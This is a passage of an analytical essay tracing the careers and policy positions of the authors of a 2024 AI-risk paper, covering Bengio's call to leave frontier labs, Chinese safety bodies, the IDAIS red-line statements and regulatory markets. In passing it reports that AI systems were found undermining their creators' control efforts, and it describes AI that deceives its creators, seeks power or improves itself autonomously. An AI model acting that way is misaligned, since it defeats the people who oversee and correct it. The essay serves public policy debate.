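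The arrangement lasted little more than three months. On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, citing clashing work styles (Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Meta's spokesman was talking about the group, but Song co-founded Virtue AI, so her job at Meta has very probably ended too. She also held a professorship. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists her at Berkeley, where she also co-directs a research centre on decentralised AI.

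### Cars, cameras and tables

Shalev-Shwartz has long been both a professor at the Hebrew University and chief technology officer of Mobileye. He has also started companies with Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua. One is Mentee Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots that Mobileye agreed to buy in January 2026 for about $900 million. Another is AA-I Technologies, where the two have worked on AI that reasons like a top expert in a particular field, which is much closer to frontier AI than a braking system is.

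His most relevant paper on safety is *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, which he wrote with Shaked Shammah and Shashua in 2020. They complained that common definitions of misalignment were so broad that they made all technology unsafe. They wanted to distinguish harm that a system causes without any plan from harm that it brings about strategically, against its designer's wishes. They argued that most machine learning then in use posed only the first problem, though careless developers could create the second. Companies had not yet begun selling AI agents that make plans. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

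At Mobileye he has preferred explicit rules to trusting a trained system. For example, he and his colleagues worked out how far a car must stay behind another to stop in time if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. Engineers can check a rule like that without knowing how the car's neural networks work. A similar rule to prevent loss of control of AI would be valuable, but nobody knows how to write "do not gain too much influence" as an equation.

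Darrell's start-up, Prompt AI, made an app that recognised people, pets and objects on home security cameras. In October 2025 CNBC reported that Apple was close to a deal for its staff and technology and that the app would shut down. This isn't evidence that Darrell himself went to Apple. Like Abbeel, Dragan and Shalev-Shwartz, he isn't quoted in the Oxford press release, and it's hard to tell from his signature alone how worried he is.

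In 2024, Hutter told the University of Oxford that "we need more research on AI, not less", but focused on safety. He thought the right regulation would make it profitable for companies to move resources from capability to safety, and that academics should remain free to study less powerful open-source systems. He later co-founded Prior Labs, which raised €9 million in early 2025. Its main model, TabPFN, learns from millions of artificial datasets and can then fill in a missing column in a table it has never seen, such as a hospital's patient records. TabPFN is close to the kind of small, predictable model that he and his co-authors wanted to spare from most regulation. When he and his colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2025, he still listed his affiliations in Freiburg and Tübingen alongside the company.

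### Should safety-minded researchers leave?

Six days after the news about Virtue AI, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies. He urges them to think honestly about whether their work is helping to bring humanity "towards the brink".

He starts by admitting that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't trust chief executives to stop, given their shareholders and rivals, or expect governments to regulate in time. He rejects the argument that one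 country or company must get there first to stop the others, since none of them is ready to do it safely. He adds that organisations such as LawZero need time and people.

Bengio has a stake in recruiting people to LawZero. Joe Benton had less of one when he came to a similar view of the companies a month earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He was about to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. I find his choice easier to defend than a move to LawZero, since it doesn't depend on a new kind of AI working. But outside evaluators still need companies to give them access, and they need someone inside who will act on what they find.

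None of the seven seems to have answered Bengio publicly. Clune's essay comes closest to a reply, but it defends building the technology more than working on safety inside a company. Dragan's research suggests a better defence, though she hasn't presented it as one. Only a developer can change how a model is trained or watch what it does before release. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did badly in internal safety tests. Outsiders couldn't have tested and stopped it at that stage, but the decision was still OpenAI's, and the company could have chosen to release the model.

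Insiders can also put pressure on governments. Dragan and Song were among 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, which Clune's company is trying to speed up. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It matters that so many people with inside knowledge said so, but they asked for the means to slow down and did not commit their employers to using them. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so signing can't have been very risky for his staff.

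Employees may find it harder to speak out without their employer's approval. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the AI race, some important colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But the following month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired disputed their dismissals and said the firings might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Insiders also lose their inside influence when their jobs end, as Song's few months at Meta suggest.

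Bengio is right that safety teams have not prevented serious incidents. He hasn't shown that there would be fewer incidents if the most worried people left. Companies could replace them with people who worry less, and the remaining staff would be less likely to object to a dangerous release. A mass departure might slow a company down, but one or two resignations probably wouldn't.

If Dragan left, Google would lose a senior person whose work is to find reasons for caution. I think she has a decent case for staying as long as she can delay or stop a release, but the public record doesn't show whether she can. Bengio's argument is much stronger against Clune and Abbeel, because their main task is to make AI more capable. They would need to show that their presence does more to make the work safer than to speed it up, and neither has done that yet.

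## Which authors stayed mainly in university work?

The remaining eleven authors have worked mainly at universities: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao, Gillian Hadfield, Yuval Noah Harari, Tegan Maharaj, Sheila McIlraith, Philip Torr, Atılım Güneş Baydin and Daniel Kahneman, who died two months before publication. At least three have moved since the paper came out: Hadfield to Johns Hopkins, Gao to Fudan and Maharaj to Montréal. Yao and Xue also help lead the organisation that represents China in international talks on AI safety.

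### Yao and Xue

In June 2026 Yao was dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Xue is still dean of Schwarzman College and head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Yao and Zhang also had roles in 2024.

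Yao and Xue are both among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the UK AISI. But the British institute tests models, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and research centres that represents China abroad and advises the government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest found its leaders' claim of government support credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship. They suspected that officials backed it largely to have a place in international discussions, and that the officials' priority at home was economic growth. Yao and Xue clearly have access to officials, but it is much harder to show that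 they have changed what Chinese companies must do.

Xue has advised the government since before CnAISDA existed. He chaired a Ministry of Science and Technology committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that AI should always remain under human control. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

Yao's warnings are as stark as Hinton's. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He returned to the subject there a year later. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports that Yao thought AI with general human-level abilities was arriving faster than expected, and that it lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional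 algorithms. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large neural network will behave. Yao is well placed to notice this gap because he won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation.

Zeng Yi, another leader of CnAISDA, told a meeting at the US Capitol on 30 April 2026 that the work of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing may rule out AI that is provably 100% safe. Their work shows that no single method can settle every question about every program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program if it was designed to be checked, but companies don't design their large models that way.

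Xue also spoke at the Capitol meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened, on the same panel as Krueger. According to a transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue said that international efforts on AI had been fragmented and "not very effective" because the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and rivalry makes it hard for the leading countries to agree.

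He calls his remedy agile governance. Regulators should act quickly, accept that their first rules will have gaps, and update them later. Governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together. He would avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, except when the public interest is in clear danger.

This sounds milder than "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in which Xue and his co-authors asked for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences and legal liability for foreseeable harm. The two positions are compatible if a model that might escape human control counts as a clear danger. But he gave no example of what would count, and a regulator that depends on companies' goodwill may be slow to decide.

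Xue also objected to the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. He wanted them to work together on safety standards and to help poorer countries, because he was frightened by a world where only a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools. The *Science* paper mentions fair distribution only briefly. Some Americans were unimpressed by the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Xue's case is strongest for things like shared testing methods, which help both countries whoever is ahead, and weaker for limits on development, since the leader would have to give up more.

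Even so, Xue may support such limits. Zeng told the meeting that he, Xue and a third panellist had backed the Statement on Superintelligence, the 2025 call for a prohibition. If so, Xue is at least the fifth of the paper's 25 authors to back it.

### Zhang and Gao

Zhang is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is also a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. He is more enthusiastic about AI than Yao, at least in the Chinese press. In Chen's interview for the *Global Times*, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, Zhang predicted that robots might outnumber people in ten years, because their "brains" would have matured and they would cost about as much as phones. He also said that China had a chance to lead an AI revolution.

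In March 2026 Zhang told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, that someone must be clearly responsible for every AI agent (GMT8 Press' *Zhang Yaqin* (2026)). If an agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim would know who was responsible. That would give owners a good reason to restrict their agents. It would help much less if an owner could no longer stop an agent, since a court can punish the owner only after the damage. Zhang has also backed work that addresses this problem more directly, saying in 2023 that it was "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in frontier safety research (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

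Gao has moved from one Shanghai university to another. The *Science* paper listed him at East China University of Political Science and Law. By July 2025, when he signed a joint statement on AI systems that deceive their makers, he was a professor in Fudan University's school of international relations and public affairs. A Fudan staff page, *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025), confirms the post.

Xue and Zhang put more weight than most of their Western co-authors on development, access and cooperation with companies. But nationality is a poor guide to how worried someone is. Yao sounds closer to Hinton than to Zhang, and Hutter in Germany also wants more AI research. The setting may also matter, because scholars who want to influence policy in China have good reason to present safety as something that helps growth. Singer and colleagues point out that academics are a main channel for policy ideas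 there and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

All four Chinese authors have signed a call for "red lines", things that AI must never do, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At each of these meetings, scientists and policy experts discuss a problem for a few days and sign a joint statement. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, organised it (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023)), and the Safe AI Forum now runs the series.

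The names for the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, Tsinghua IIIS names only the most prominent signatories, so others may have signed.

| Meeting | Signatories among the 25 | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Hadfield, Russell, Song, Yao, Zhang | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
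| Beijing, March 2024 | Bengio, Hadfield, Hinton, Russell, Song, Xue, Yao, Zhang | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Bengio, Hadfield, Hinton, Russell, Xue, Yao | Emergency agreements, safety assurance, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Bengio, Gao, Hadfield, Hinton, Russell, Xue, Yao, Zhang | Safety checks on developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
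| London, April 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Joint prevention of cyber and biological attacks that use AI |

The Beijing group wanted to ban AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Clune didn't sign, and the rule on self-improvement, read strictly, would cover what his company is trying to build.

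In Venice the scientists turned to verification and emergency planning, because red lines are of little use unless someone can detect when a developer crosses them and respond. They called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase Chinese institutions had used two months earlier in a paper whose drafting Xue led. By the Shanghai meeting they also had evidence to discuss. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

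The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints in full, is mostly about people who misuse AI. The signatories expected that within a year terrorists, criminals and even individuals with few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They feared attacks on hospitals, water supplies and electricity grids. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that a supplier could refuse to make part of a dangerous pathogen.

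Washington and Beijing could probably agree on this agenda more easily than on a halt to superintelligence, since both have reason to fear attacks by terrorists and criminals. It still disadvantages developers that let anyone download their models, as China's DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. The signatories singled out such releases for delay because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

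After the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS, which organised the meetings, reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, but that enthusiasm did not commit them to a treaty.

### Hadfield and regulatory markets

Hadfield was at the University of Toronto when the *Science* paper came out in May 2024. By early September she had moved to Johns Hopkins University in the United States, where she is Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. Her advisory role at OpenAI had ended in 2023.

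At the Venice meeting that September, she worked on a plan for emergencies. If developers found that a model had started to improve itself autonomously, she asked, "who are you going to call?" Tobin reported the remark in *The New York Times*.

Her most distinctive idea is the regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed it in 2019 and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). Their starting point is that governments rarely have the expertise to write detailed rules for AI or the speed to keep them up to date, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest.

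Under their proposal, the government sets a target, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will meet it. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which. The private regulator sets the detailed requirements and checks whether its clients meet them. The government monitors the regulators and can revoke the licence of any that misses the target. If this works, competition rewards whoever finds better or cheaper ways to make AI safe.

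The main objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the firms that rated their products. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by policing the results. That is reasonable for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent enough to count, but much harder for loss of control, where a careless regulator could have a perfect record until the first disaster.

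How governments pay regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han found, using a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught, so regulators have little left to catch and lose the incentive to invest in better tests. The researchers suggest paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. But the government then has to know what they missed, which requires some of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

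### Harari and *Nexus*

Harari teaches history at the Hebrew University and is a distinguished research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In September 2024 he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks.

He argues that people became powerful by cooperating in very large groups, and that shared information holds those groups together whether or not it is true. More information therefore doesn't automatically make a society wiser. Elections, courts, a free press and science protect a society by helping it find and correct its own mistakes.

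Harari thinks AI threatens this ability because, unlike a printing press, it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. If AI systems decide who gets a loan or what news people see, for reasons nobody understands, people may be unable to spot the errors, let alone correct them. Dictators are vulnerable too, because an AI system that controls what they know can end up controlling them.

The book gives good reasons to protect institutions that correct mistakes. It is less useful for judging how likely AI is to escape control, because history has no earlier case of a technology that acts by itself. Harari was still stressing that difference at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He also asked political leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons.

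### Maharaj, McIlraith, Torr and Baydin

Maharaj has moved from Toronto to HEC Montréal, a business school, and to Mila. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* already listed Mila as Maharaj's affiliation in May 2025. The 2026 edition lists Maharaj and Bengio on its steering committee (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Singapore Consensus 2026*).

In 2023 Maharaj, Krueger, Alan Chan and others wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They argued that AI systems become more agentic as they need fewer instructions, affect the world more directly, pursue goals and plan further ahead. They said this doesn't excuse the people who build the systems, because a company is still responsible for choosing to release a system whose actions it can't predict.

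McIlraith, a computer scientist at Toronto, wants international agreements like those on nuclear and biological weapons. She told the University of Oxford that countries must restrict the development and use of AI and share information so that they can check one another's compliance. Inspectors would find a finished AI model harder to detect than enriched uranium, because it is a file that someone can copy in minutes. They would have a better chance of catching a violation during training, which takes enormous data centres for a frontier model.

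Torr, at Oxford, thought the benefits of AI would outweigh the harm "if we tread carefully". But he feared that control of society by governments and companies could end in a totalitarian state.

McIlraith's remedy and Torr's fear can lead to opposite policies. A strict treaty would leave fewer organisations with the most powerful AI, which might reduce the risk of an accident but give a government or company more of the control that Torr fears. Making models freely available spreads that power but also helps the attackers whom the London signatories worried about. In 2024 Torr, Darrell and others published a position paper in favour of responsible open-sourcing of generative AI in the near and medium term, though they didn't call for every model to be released. Torr also wanted firm commitments from governments and companies. Two people who signed the same warning could therefore disagree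 about whether to release a particular model.

Baydin, also at Oxford, is best known for work on automatic differentiation, which computers use to calculate how to adjust a neural network during training. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk before the *Science* paper came out.

### Kahneman

Kahneman, an emeritus professor at Princeton, spent his career studying errors in human judgement, and this shaped what he said about AI. In *Noise* (2021), he, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued that simple rules and algorithms often make better judgements than experts, partly because they always give the same answer to the same case. In an interview with *The Observer* that May, he said "Clearly AI is going to win" against human intelligence, and called how people would adjust a fascinating problem. He was talking about ability and didn't predict that AI would escape human control.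 His approval of the *Science* manuscript shortly before his death is better evidence that he had come to take that danger seriously.
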